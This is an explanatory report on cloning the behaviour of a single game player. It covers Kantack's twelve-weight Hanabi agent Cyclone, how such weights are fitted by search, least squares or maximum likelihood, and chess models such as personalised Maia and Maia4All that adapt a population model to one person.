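# Behaviour cloning of a single player: building human-like game agents and measuring how human they are

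## What it means to copy one player

Behaviour cloning builds a computer player by training a program to predict the decisions people made in recorded games. Most such programs imitate many players at once. Cloning a single player means imitating one person, so that the program attacks, waits or blunders where that person would.

*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "mimetic model" for an algorithm that learns from one individual's data and can then simulate that individual in new situations. This is hard because the model has to produce moves in positions the person never met, which a database of their old games can't do. Games suit this kind of modelling because the legal actions are finite and a computer can record each one exactly. Chess and the card game Hanabi matter most for the rest of this report.

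### Policies, logs and log loss

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation in a game. For example, a policy might give three sensible moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A log is a list of the situations a player faced, each with the action the player chose. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the actions in a log, and the resulting policy is called a clone.

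*Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) describes behaviour cloning as reducing a sequence of decisions to supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with answers. The program gets no information about which moves were good. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to build a strong player, an agent instead experiments and learns from rewards such as points or wins.

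Training a clone means searching for the policy that minimises

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where N is the number of decisions in the log, sᵢ is a situation, aᵢ is the action the person took there, and p is the probability the policy gave to that action. L is the log loss. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, used the same quantity, summed instead of averaged, to imitate a large population of players of the strategy game StarCraft II, and they liken it to training a language model. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, minimised it for one chess player at a time.

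If a log contains three decisions, and a policy gave the actions the player took probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, the negative natural logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39. Their mean, 0.77, is the log loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss, here about 2.15. A policy that always spread its probability evenly over k actions would have a perplexity of exactly k, so this policy did about as well as an even guess between two actions. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 is perfect. A policy that gives zero probability to an action the player then takes has infinite loss, so a clone needs to leave a little probability on unlikely actions.

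A perfect clone can still have a perplexity above 1. Suppose a player in some situation gives a hint seven times out of ten and discards a card the other three. The log loss is lowest when the policy assigns those actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which gives a perplexity of 1.84. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation in the player's own choices. Tang and colleagues point out that even the same chess player does not always repeat a decision in the same position.

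If the policy instead puts 0.99 on the hint, its favourite action is still right seven times in ten, but its perplexity rises to about 4. Agreement, the share of decisions in which the policy's choice matches the person's, can hide such differences. Tang and colleagues tested two chess models of the general playing population, Maia and Maia-2, which agreed with 51.3% and 51.5% of moves but had perplexities of 5.45 and 4.53. Either score means little unless it is measured on held-out data, decisions that the programmer keeps out of training and uses only for testing, because a program could memorise its log.

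### Hanabi, and a hint that needs a convention

In Hanabi, the players work as a team to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, running from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own. The deck has 50 cards. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5.

On each turn a player does one of three things:

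- Give a hint, which costs one of the team's eight information tokens. The hint names a colour or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches.
- Discard a card and draw another, which recovers a token. Players can do this only when the team has spent at least one.
- Play a card. If it is the next one its stack needs, it goes on the stack. If not, the team loses the card and takes a strike.

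Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team takes its third strike, or when each player has had one last turn after someone draws the final card. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25, but under the published rules a team with three strikes scores zero. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) note in *The Hanabi Challenge* that much of the earlier research counted the cards played before the third strike, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

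Bard and colleagues calculate that the limited supply of tokens allows a team at most 29 hints in a game, too few for the players to tell each other both the colour and the number of the 25 cards they want to play. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than it literally states.

Suppose Ana and Ben have played the red 1 and nothing else. Nobody has discarded a red card, and Ben sees none in Ana's hand. Ana tells Ben that his second card is his only red one. Nine red cards are unaccounted for: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 2 would succeed, so on a literal reading of the hint the card is playable with probability 2/9, or 22%, and playing it would be reckless.

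But people who play Hanabi often single out a card because it is playable. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) built this habit into a Hanabi agent. The rules don't determine how Ben should interpret Ana's hint. If they share this habit, he concludes that the card she singled out must be the red 2 and plays it, but if their habit were to hint at cards worth saving, he should keep it.

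A habit like this is a convention, a shared regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how much conventions help. For 9,017 plays from 425 human games, they computed the chance that each play would fail on a literal reading, much as in Ben's case. The plays actually failed 26 percentage points less often than this predicts. Conventions may not explain the whole gap, since a partner who merely tends to hint at playable cards would also produce one. These players also come from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so the gap is probably smaller in the average casual game at home.

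### Playing well, playing like people, playing like this person

Chess is the best example of how these three easily confused aims differ. A chess rating measures a player's skill as a single number. It rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes most when the result is a surprise. On Lichess, a large free chess site, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time.

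*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) distinguishes predicting the move a human will play from finding the best move. The paper tested versions of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, that were weakened in the standard way, by limiting how many moves ahead they could search. Weakening the program did not make it better at predicting weaker players. All versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and the strongest ones were the best predictors of players at almost every level.

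Maia, which the same researchers trained on human games, matched up to about 53% of human moves. Letting Maia search ahead, which is where much of a chess program's strength comes from, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The best figure for the general population is now 57.1%, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report for Maia-3 in *Chessformer*, on a test where the original Maia gets 51.6%. They also used the same network design to make a leading chess engine stronger. The design served both aims only because they trained it separately for each, using human games for Maia-3 and the engine's games against itself for the engine.

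In Hanabi, too, an agent can outscore people without playing like them. The strongest agent that Fukushima and Puphal examined averaged 24.2 points, against 18.5 for the people in their main collection, but it relied on conventions less than the people did.

According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), Maia and Maia-2 capture the general style of a skill group, not the style of a specific player. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) captured more of individual players' styles in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, where they gained over 4 points of agreement by adapting Maia to players who each had thousands of games.

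### Why the average player may be nobody

A hundred Hanabi players could all meet the same situation many times, with fifty always hinting and fifty always discarding. A policy trained on all their decisions together would get its lowest log loss by giving each action a probability of 0.5, which is a perplexity of 2. Each player always chooses the same action, so a clone of any one of them could reach a perplexity of 1.

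The problem is harder to see with sixty hinters and forty discarders. The pooled policy's most likely action is then to hint, which matches 60% of all decisions. That score seems acceptable, but the policy matches every decision by the hinters and none by the discarders.

The problem gets worse when the pooled policy has to play, because a partner can't learn to rely on a policy that hints on one turn and discards on the next in identical situations. Conventions make this worse still, because averaging two signalling systems can produce a signal that means nothing. Of the agents that Bard and colleagues trained independently, one used colour hints to signal that its partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard. Another used them to signal which card to play, so a blend of the two would be a worse partner than either.

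Grouping players by rating helps only if the habit correlates with skill, and two equally strong players can easily have opposite habits. A model that also takes earlier moves as input may do better, since it can infer from them which kind of player it is predicting. Where nearly everyone does the same thing, pooling players' data does no harm and supplies far more examples than one person's log. Other people's data can therefore help a clone, provided something in the model distinguishes the target player from the rest.

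### What people want such clones for

The most obvious use of a clone is practice. A chess player preparing for a tournament could play a clone of the next opponent, take moves back to try alternatives, or use a superhuman engine to find the clone's weaknesses. McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe this scenario in their paper on mimetic models, but say it is an open question whether it works better than the traditional method of studying the opponent's past games. Similar products are already on the market. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) mentions Play Magnus and the bots on Chess.com, which offer opponents modelled on particular players by undisclosed methods.

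A tutor could use a clone of a student to see where that student goes wrong, which is more useful than knowing where players of the same rating go wrong. *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability* (Kantack, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) pursued this idea in Hanabi. Clones can also stand in for people who are absent, as in *Amadeus* (2026), where models of individual grandmasters play each other. Researchers also need stand-ins because testing an agent with real people is slow and expensive.

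The last use is as a training partner, which is needed because self-play, the easier alternative, so often fails. In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself, whereas in cross-play it plays with different agents. Self-play makes it easy for an agent to practise for millions of games. In a cooperative game, though, the copies settle on conventions that work between them, and a newcomer has no way of knowing what those are. Kantack explains that the agent has been learning to collaborate with its identical twin, which is different from collaborating with a person.

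*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse agents trained by ordinary self-play score in two-player Hanabi when their partners are unfamiliar. The agents averaged 24.5 points with their own copies, 15.6 with agents from separate runs of the same training method, 13.6 with bots cloned from human games, and 4.0 with a bot that follows conventions people use.

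Some agents can now avoid this failure. Chirra and colleagues gave language models a written description of the human conventions and had them write Hanabi-playing programs. They then trained new agents by self-play while nudging them towards those programs' choices. The best of these agents scored 22.0 with the convention bot and 21.8 with the human clones. This approach works where a community has written down its conventions, but one person's private habits are usually recorded only in the log of what they did, so a clone can still help there.

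Whether copying one player works depends on several steps. The builder first has to fit a policy to a log that may be tiny (Kantack's held 376 decisions, all the author's own), and then see what other players' logs can add. The builder then measures how often the clone agrees with decisions it has not seen, and considers which faults a good score can miss. After that, the clone must play whole games, where its own mistakes can lead to situations that are not in its log. It is worth training a partner alongside the clone, and testing whether that partner also plays well with people, only after these steps.

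## Fitting a clone to a few hundred decisions

Nicholas Kantack built the Hanabi agent Cyclone at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in 2021. One version is a clone of Kantack himself, fitted to a log of 376 of his decisions, perhaps a dozen games' worth. By comparison, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used about 235,000 games to train a neural network that imitates Hanabi players in general.

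Kantack needed so little data because Hanabi players supplied most of the model by hand. They listed the features to consider, and Kantack used the log only to estimate how much weight each one should get.

### Twelve factors and their weights

On its turn, Cyclone considers every legal action. In the two-player game there are at most 20: five cards to play, five to discard, and ten hints (five colours and five numbers). Each action gets a score

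y = h · w = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₁₂w₁₂

and Cyclone takes the action with the highest score, without looking any further ahead. The list h describes the action. It has one entry for each of twelve factors, and most entries are the probability that the action leads to some event, such as playing a card that fits on its stack. The list w holds the weights, which set how good or bad each event is. While h differs for every action and situation, w stays fixed, so the weights amount to the agent's style of play.

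Kantack consulted intermediate players when choosing the factors and added more over time to make the agent's play more human. The table shows the weights for the clone, which Kantack calls the human-like version, and for a version trained to score well in self-play.

| Group | Factor | Human-like | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | Playing a playable card | 1 | 11 |
| Play | Playing an unplayable card, fewer than two strikes | −1 | −1 |
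| Play | Playing an unplayable card, two strikes | 3 | 3 |
| Play | Partner playing a playable card | 1.5 | 2 |
| Play | Partner playing an unplayable card | 0 | 1 |
| Discard | Discarding a card that is not endangered | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Discard | Discarding an unneeded card | 0.25 | 0 |
| Conventions | Playing a singled-out card | 3 | 5 |
| Conventions | Hint that singles out a playable card | 3 | 2 |
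| Conventions | Hint that singles out an unplayable card | 0 | −4 (or 4) |
| Conventions | Discarding a singled-out card | −0.5 | −3 |
| Conventions | Any hint, per information token held | 0.5 | 0 |

A card is endangered if the team has not played a copy of it and only one copy remains. A card is unneeded if it can no longer score. A hint singles out a card if the receiver learns something new about that card alone. For example, "these are your two red cards" singles one out if the receiver already knew that the other was red.

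The last factor is the number of tokens left rather than a probability. With all eight left, the clone gives any hint 4 points for this factor alone, four times what it gives a play that is certain to succeed. With one left, it gives the hint 0.5 points.

To value a hint, Cyclone also needs a guess about what the partner will do next. It assumes that the partner will play a card with a probability equal to the chance, from the partner's side of the table, that the card is playable:

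P(partner plays card i) = (unseen playable cards that fit the hints about card i) / (unseen cards that fit those hints)

At the start of a game, if Ben sees no 1s in Ana's hand, 15 of the 45 cards he can't see are 1s, so under the formula he plays any given card with probability 1/3. If Ana tells him that a card is a 1, the probability for that card rises to 1. The same formula, with "not endangered" in place of "playable", predicts his discards.

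These numbers don't form a probability distribution. Ben's 1 is certainly playable and also certainly safe to discard, so the model assigns probability 1 to both playing it and discarding it. Kantack argues that the weights absorb any correction during training, but they can do so only on average, because each weight is a single number and the overcounting varies from turn to turn.

Some knowledge of the game is also built into the factors. People tend to keep 5s, because discarding one lowers the highest score the team can still reach. Cyclone treats a card as unneeded once it is too many steps ahead of its stack for the number of cards left in the deck. No card meets this condition at the start. When the deck is down to 29 cards, Cyclone can discard the 5 of any colour whose 1 nobody has played, and the limit tightens as the deck shrinks further. A plain weighted sum could not have produced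 this rule by itself.

### One decision in two styles

Suppose the team has one strike and no information tokens, so hints are unavailable. Cyclone can discard a card that is certainly safe to lose, or play a card with a 50% chance of being playable. Leaving the other factors aside, the clone's scores are:

- discard: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1
- play: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

The clone discards. With the self-play weights, discarding is worth 0.8 and playing is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−1) = 5.0, so that version plays.

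The same sum gives the threshold at which each version risks playing a card. If p is the chance that the card is playable, the clone plays it when p − (1 − p) > 0.1, which means p > 0.55. The self-play version plays it when 11p − (1 − p) > 0.8, or p > 0.15. If the chance is 30%, the self-play version plays the card and the clone doesn't, although both use the same factors.

Leaving out a factor can matter as much as changing a weight. Kantack illustrates the method with a similar choice and the clone's weights of 1 and 0.1, but leaves out the penalty for failed plays. The risky card then scores 0.5, and the agent plays it.

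The weights also give the clone a convention. In the earlier example, Ana told Ben that his second card was his only red one. Taken literally, that hint left a 2/9 probability that the card was playable. Without the convention factors, the clone would score playing it at 2/9 − 7/9 = −0.56 and look for a better move. The weight of 3 for playing a singled-out card raises the score to 2.44, so the clone treats the hint as a signal to play the card.

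A few of the published weights should be read with caution. The self-play weight for a hint that singles out an unplayable card is −4 in Kantack's paper but 4 in *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability*. The negative sign is much more plausible, because the self-play version readily plays singled-out cards, and rewarding hints at unplayable ones would lead its partner to play them and incur strikes.

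The weight of 3 for a failed play at two strikes, which appears in both papers, is also odd because it rewards the mistake that ends the game. Training for high scores would hardly have produced that, so a missing minus sign seems more likely. Anyone rebuilding Cyclone from the table should check both weights.

### Searching for the weights

Kantack started from weights that intermediate players had guessed, and first improved them for self-play. Each round of the search tried four of the weights at three levels each (a little lower, unchanged and a little higher), which makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Copies of Cyclone played 200 games with each combination, or 16,200 games a round, and the best combination became the starting point for the next round. The search ended when a round's best combination was the one it had started from.

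Testing only four weights at a time kept the search manageable, since testing all twelve at three levels would have meant 531,441 combinations. But the search can stop when no small change to four weights improves the fit, even if a larger change would.

For the clone, Kantack kept the procedure but ranked the combinations by their agreement with the log. With the best weights, the clone chose the same action as Kantack in 64.2% of the 376 situations. No whole number of decisions gives exactly that figure (241 would be 64.1% and 242 would be 64.4%), so perhaps ties between actions counted as fractions. A news story from Johns Hopkins APL gives 500 moves and 70% accuracy, but not how Kantack measured the accuracy, so the figures in the papers are safer to use.

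Some of that agreement would have occurred without the log. *Instructive artificial intelligence* notes that the versions of Cyclone trained for other purposes also agreed with Kantack considerably. Two sensible players often do the same thing, and all the versions use factors that people chose. Only the gain over those versions comes from fitting the weights to Kantack's decisions.

### Why so little data can be enough

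Each decision in the log carries more information than a single right or wrong mark. When a player picks one of 20 actions, the weights have to score it above 19 others, and each comparison is a condition of the form

(h_chosen − h_rejected) · w > 0.

So 376 decisions give up to 7,144 conditions on the twelve weights. Many of these conditions are redundant, and if the player is inconsistent, no set of weights can satisfy them all. Still, there are about 31 decisions for every weight.

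Psychologists regularly fit models of this size to people. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, estimated nine weights and a measure of consistency for each participant from 100 choices between two options. Their simulations showed that they needed about that many choices. They could design the choices so that the options differed clearly on every attribute, whereas a Hanabi log contains only the situations that came up in play. If a player rarely reached two strikes, even a long log contains little evidence of how that player behaves there.

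A model this small can't learn a habit that its factors don't describe. Suppose a player always discards the oldest card that nobody has hinted at. Any two cards without hints have the same chances of being playable and of being endangered, so they get the same h and the same score whatever the weights are. More data would not help, so someone would have to notice the habit and add a factor for card age.

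In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) started from a well-tested model of how people play 4-in-a-row, a larger relative of noughts and crosses. The model combines weighted features of the board with a search several moves ahead. To find what this model missed, they trained a neural network on 10.9 million games and looked for positions where the network predicted people's moves but the model didn't.

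The model's log loss was 0.30 per move higher than the network's. Comparing the two led to three additions, including a bias in the opening, but a version with altered weights for defence closed only about 0.03 of the gap. The hand-picked features had therefore missed a good deal, most of which was hard to add back. Finding what they missed took more data than any single player can supply.

Kantack acknowledged that the twelve factors came from the speculation of a few players and hoped for a way to discover factors automatically, which language models may now provide. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) have a language model propose and revise formulas for people's behaviour. One component rejects formulas with an invalid structure and another removes redundant parameters. On three behavioural tasks,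 the resulting models performed about as well as models built for those tasks. It is less clear that the method would find the right factors for Hanabi from a log of 376 decisions, because many different formulas would fit the log about equally well.

A more basic problem with the 64.2% is that Kantack reports no held-out test. Besides having a sampling error of about five points either way, the figure measures how well the weights fit the decisions used to choose them, so it is probably too high as a forecast for new decisions. With only twelve weights, the overestimate may be modest. But Kantack also extended the list of factors to make the agent more human-like, and if the same log guided those changes, the factors were fitted to it as well as the weights. It would have been easy to run a fairer test by fitting the weights to all but one game, predicting the decisions in the missing game,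 and repeating this for every game in the log.

### What players believe about their own weights

The log is needed even when players can name the factors they use, because they may not be able to state the weights accurately. According to Johns Hopkins APL, Kantack wrote down his factors with a value for each, and Cyclone used them to make a first copy of him. Fitting the agent to his recorded moves produced a more accurate copy, but only by changing the values he had given. Kantack called this "a shocking result" because the agent had found something in his play that he hadn't seen himself. *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability* describes the changes as significant and concludes that players could not accurately report their own weights.

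The stated weights predicted play less well than the fitted ones, but this comparison favours the fitted weights. A search that starts from someone's guess and keeps any change that improves agreement will beat the guess on the same log, even if the guess was good. Showing that players misjudge themselves would require the fitted weights to predict held-out decisions better too.

Better-controlled experiments disagree about how well people know their weights. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had people choose between hypothetical schools and then state how much each attribute had counted. The stated weights correlated with weights inferred from the choices at an average of 0.34 to 0.54, depending on the study. Because both measurements are noisy, even simulated people with perfect self-knowledge reached only 0.79 in the first study, so people know their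 weights better than the raw correlations suggest. The stated and inferred weights predicted different choices in 16% to 21% of cases.

Morris and colleagues found much better self-knowledge. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of choices between homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. They argue that earlier work underestimated people by assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes. They estimate that only 40% of participants did this, while many relied on a single attribute. Excluding those who used a single attribute lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

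Both teams showed participants the attributes in a table or a short list. Hanabi players have to work out for themselves how likely a card is to be playable, and Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of influences that are less explicit. Hanabi players therefore probably know their weights less well than these participants did. Even so, a stated weight is better than a random one, so it was sensible for Kantack to start the search from players' guesses.

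### Correcting the weights by least squares

A player who misjudges their current weights can't do much with the advice to value safe discards at 0.8. "Value discards more" is easier to follow, because it describes a change from whatever the player does now. Kantack and five colleagues developed a way of calculating such changes in *Instructive artificial intelligence*, and called it instruction. The same calculation can fit a clone, by correcting an agent's weights towards a player's recorded decisions:

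1. Score every action in every recorded situation with the current weights.
2. Where the agent's favourite differs from the player's action, write down target scores that would put the player's action on top. Suppose playing scores 5, hinting 3 and discarding 2, but the player discarded. The scores above the discard average 4, so the target lowers playing to 4, raises discarding to just over 4, and leaves hinting at 3.
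3. Find the change in the weights that comes closest to turning the current scores into the targets.
4. Apply the change and start again.

For the third step, stack the h lists of all the actions in all the situations into one large table, H̃. If the desired changes in the scores are d, the task is to choose the change in weights, δw, that minimises

‖H̃ δw − d‖²

This is a least-squares problem, the same calculation that fits a straight line to scattered points, and a computer solves it almost instantly. With 376 situations and 20 actions in each, there are 7,520 equations for twelve unknowns, so an exact solution is very unlikely. A correction can even reduce agreement, because the scores can move closer to their targets overall while the right action no longer scores highest.

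To teach a player, the method finds the changes that would make a strong agent imitate the player, then reverses their sign. It drops the changes that matter least, so the player has only a few things to remember. Johns Hopkins APL describes a later experiment in which people who received such instructions improved their decisions significantly more than people who were told which move to make.

To test the method, the team copied the self-play version of Cyclone, raised the copy's weight from 0.8 to 10 for discarding a card that is not endangered, and applied 40 corrections. Agreement rose to 68%, but *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability* is inconsistent about what this agreement was measured against. According to the main text, the agent learned from the 376 human decisions. The text compares the 68% with the 64% from the earlier search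 and adds that the corrections took minutes, while the search took hours. According to the figure caption, the agent learned to imitate the self-play version, and the curve shows agreement between the two agents.

If the text is right, the method matched about 14 more of Kantack's decisions than the search did, again without a held-out test. If the caption is right, the 68% doesn't measure how well the method imitated a person. It is also a rather poor result, because the self-play version's own weights would have given 100% agreement. Until someone repeats the experiment, 64.2% is the better figure for how closely Cyclone matched Kantack.

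### Different weights, same decisions

During those corrections, some weights that had been right at the start drifted to new values. The team took this to show that different weights can describe the same strategy. This is weak evidence, because at 68% agreement the new weights were not producing the same decisions. The general point is correct, though, and easy to show.

Doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Less obviously, the weights can also change relative to each other without changing some decisions. In the earlier choice between a safe discard and a risky play, the clone's weights were 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0.1 for the discard, so it played when the probability of success, p, was above 0.55. Weights of 1, −2 and −0.35 give the same threshold, since p − 2(1 − p) > −0.35 also means p > 0.55. The discard's weight is now slightly negative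 instead of slightly positive, but the agent behaves exactly as before in this kind of choice.

A finite log also leaves the player's exact threshold uncertain. If every risky card in the log was either under 40% or over 70% likely to be playable, any threshold between those figures predicts the player's decisions equally well.

*Instructive artificial intelligence* gives a different reason, which is mistaken. It argues that in any one situation, some change in the weights must leave every score the same, because the table of h lists has more rows (20) than columns (12). But extra rows make that less likely, since each adds a score that has to stay fixed. Such changes do exist within a single situation, because a team can't have fewer than two strikes and two strikes at once, so one of those weights has no effect on the scores. Over a varied log, that freedom mostly disappears. The remaining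 freedom comes from seeing only which action ranked first, not the scores.

The table of weights therefore can't be read as a description of what Kantack values. A threshold such as 55% is safer to interpret because it is a testable prediction about behaviour.

### Fitting the same weights by maximum likelihood

Kantack's search maximised agreement directly. The more usual approach is to turn the scores into probabilities, with a formula called softmax, and minimise the log loss:

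p(a) = exp(y_a) / Σ_b exp(y_b)

Actions with higher scores get higher probabilities, but lower-scoring actions still get some. Maximum likelihood means choosing the weights that give the recorded actions the highest probability, which is the same as minimising the log loss.

The size of the weights now matters as well as their direction. If the choice is between a discard worth 0.1 and a play worth 0, softmax gives the discard a probability of 52%. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change the clone's favourite move but raises its probability to 73%. Larger weights describe a more consistent player, but agreement doesn't measure this consistency.

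Maximum likelihood also makes the search much easier. Most small changes to the weights alter no decision, so agreement stays the same until a decision flips, and then it jumps. This gives a search no slope to follow, which is why Kantack had to try 81 combinations at a time. The log loss changes smoothly. Bierlaire notes in *Maximum likelihood estimation* that when the scores are weighted sums, the likelihood has no peak other than the highest one under fairly weak conditions, so a program can start anywhere and climb to the best weights.

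At that point the fitted clone's expected totals match the player's actual totals. For example, if a player's hints singled out a playable card 60 times in the log, the clone's probabilities of giving such a hint would also add up to 60 over the same situations.

Statisticians have studied the alternative since 1975, when Charles Manski introduced the maximum score estimator. For choices between two options, it picks the weights that predict the most choices correctly, as Kantack's search tried to do. Mukherjee, Banerjee and Ritov (2019), in *Optimal Linear Discriminators For The Discrete Choice Model In Growing Dimensions*, note that it has no unique solution, determines the weights only up to scale, and has an error that shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, versus four times for a typical maximum likelihood estimate.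 The results for two options don't carry over exactly to Hanabi's 20, but a method that needs more data is poorly suited to a log of 376 decisions.

The advantage of maximising agreement is that it assumes less about how people make mistakes. Softmax assumes a particular pattern of errors, and if a player's errors follow another, the fitted weights can be wrong. In simulations by Mukherjee and colleagues where some choices were noisier than others, a support vector machine, which penalises wrong predictions differently, beat logistic regression, the two-option form of softmax. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out when a smooth substitute leads to the same answer as maximising correct predictions. For two options, it does under certain conditions on how the factors are distributed. The paper calls these conditions nontrivial, and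 data from Hanabi may not meet them.

For a log like Kantack's, maximum likelihood still looks better. Cyclone as published puts all its probability on one action, so its log loss becomes infinite the first time it disagrees with the player. It also can't imitate a person who sometimes hints and sometimes discards in the same situation. Using a softmax fixes both problems with the same twelve weights.

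Fitting needs a safeguard when data are scarce. If a player never discarded a singled-out card in the log, the likelihood keeps improving however far the weight for that action falls, and the clone treats a rare action as impossible. The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption made in advance about which weights are plausible. Morris and colleagues used one that kept every weight between −1 and 1.

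## Borrowing from other players when the log is small

In Kantack's clone, hand-picked factors made up for a small log. Other players' games can partly make up for one too. A builder with many people's games can train a population model, a policy that predicts what players in general do, and then adapt it to one person. The population model already predicts common plans and mistakes, so the person's log only has to show how that person differs.

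The builder has to decide how much of the model to change. The best evidence on this comes from chess, because thousands of people have left long records of their games online.

### Retraining the whole model

McIlroy-Young and colleagues took Maia, the chess model trained on games by people of similar ratings, and fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on one player's games. They let all of its weights change. They did this for 400 Lichess players with at least 20,000 games each, and for samples of 40 players with shorter histories. For each player, they trained on 80% of the games and tested on another 10%. They left the first ten plies of each test game out of the score (a ply is one move by one player) because people repeat their openings.

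Keeping part of the network fixed made the predictions worse, and so did starting from random weights. The choice of starting Maia made little difference, so they started every personal model from the version trained on players rated 1900. The table compares the personal models with the nearest Maia, the version trained on players closest in rating to the target.

| Games the player had played (at least) | Median games used for training | Nearest Maia | Personal model |
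|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,176 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 2,432 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 5,081 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 7,587 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 30,000 | 10,292 | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| 40,000 | 13,116 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Personal training made the model 3 points worse for players with the shortest logs and more than 5 points better for those with the longest. Players in the 5,000-game group had a median of only 2,432 training games, so the method starts to help somewhere between about 1,200 and 2,400 games, below the 5,000 that later papers often quote as the minimum. Each row contains different people, so the table doesn't show how one person's model improves as their log grows.

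McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that the models trained on 1,000 games overfitted, meaning they learned chance patterns in the training games that don't recur in new ones. The amount of repetition in training supports this. Every model trained on roughly 7.5 million examples, drawn repeatedly from the player's log. If a game contains 40 of the player's decisions, a log of 1,176 games holds about 47,000, so the model saw each decision about 160 times. A network with millions of weights can memorise a good deal with that much repetition. With 13,116 games, the model saw each decision only about 14 times.

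The team had also chosen the training length and step size using players with at least 10,000 games. Shorter training or smaller steps might have avoided the loss at 1,000 games, so the top row of the table may understate how well fine-tuning can work with so little data.

The gains with long logs don't come from memorised openings. By ply 30, only 0.02% of the test positions had occurred in the training games, and the personal models were still ahead. Their drawback is that each took 40 minutes to train on one graphics processor and has to be stored as a separate copy of the whole network.

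### Changing only a player vector

Maia-2, the successor to Maia, is one network for players of all ratings. It stores eleven lists of 128 numbers, one for each rating range, and combines the relevant list with the position when it predicts a move. The same position can then lead to different predictions for a beginner and an expert. Tang and colleagues extended this from rating groups to individuals. In their method, Maia4All, every person has a list of their own, called a player vector. Building one for a new player takes four steps:

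1. **Enrich the shared model.** Choose 1,100 prototypes, the 100 most active players in each rating range. Give each a vector that starts as a copy of the one for their range, then train the vectors and the network together to predict the prototypes' moves.
2. **Match the new player to the prototypes.** A second network takes a sample of someone's moves, with the position before and after each, and estimates which prototype made them. For a new player the true answer is "none of them", but the probabilities show whom the player resembles.
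3. **Average the closest vectors.** If prototype A gets a weight of 0.7 and B gets 0.3, and their vectors begin with 2 and −1, the new player's vector begins with 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1.
4. **Train the new vector.** Keep the network fixed and adjust only the 128 numbers.

The last step minimises the usual log loss, with the player's vector as an extra input to the policy. Like Kantack's twelve weights, the vector is all that differs between one player and another. Training on other people's games determines what each number in the vector does, while the meanings of Kantack's weights came from a discussion among a few players. As a result, nobody can tell what an individual entry in the vector means, whereas Kantack could identify the weight for discarding a safe card.

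Tang and colleagues tested Maia4All on 110 players who were not prototypes, ten from each rating range. They fitted each player's vector to the player's first positions of 2023 and tested it on the last 2,048 positions of that year. The table shows the results for the full method and for versions with parts left out.

| Version | Agreement, 800 positions (about 20 games) | Perplexity, 800 positions | Agreement, 20,000 positions (about 500 games) |
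|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, not adapted | 51.5% | 4.53 | 51.5% |
| No enrichment, vector starts from rating | 51.9% | 4.50 | 52.0% |
| Enrichment, vector starts from rating | 52.5% | 4.42 | 53.1% |
| Full Maia4All | 53.2% | 4.30 | 53.7% |
| Full Maia4All, shared weights also trained | 53.0% | 4.38 | 54.0% |

Twenty games gave a gain of nearly 1.8 points, and 25 times as much data added less than half a point more. Without enrichment, fitting a vector helped little with either amount of data. Tang and colleagues explain that Maia-2 had been trained with only eleven vectors, so small changes to one had little effect on its predictions. Training with 1,100 vectors made the network respond to finer differences.

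Most of the gain came in the fourth step. Before any training on the player's own moves, the averaged vector from matching scored only 51.7%, hardly better than plain Maia-2. Starting from the player's rating instead gave 50.1%, worse than Maia-2, probably because enrichment had changed the network but not the old rating vectors. Enrichment made the model easier to adapt, and matching gave the adaptation a better starting point.

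The bottom row of the table shows the same trade-off as personalised Maia, on a smaller scale. Freezing the shared weights was better by about a quarter of a point with 800 positions, but training them too was better by about a third of a point with 20,000. These differences are small, and freezing is more practical because each new player requires 128 numbers instead of a new network.

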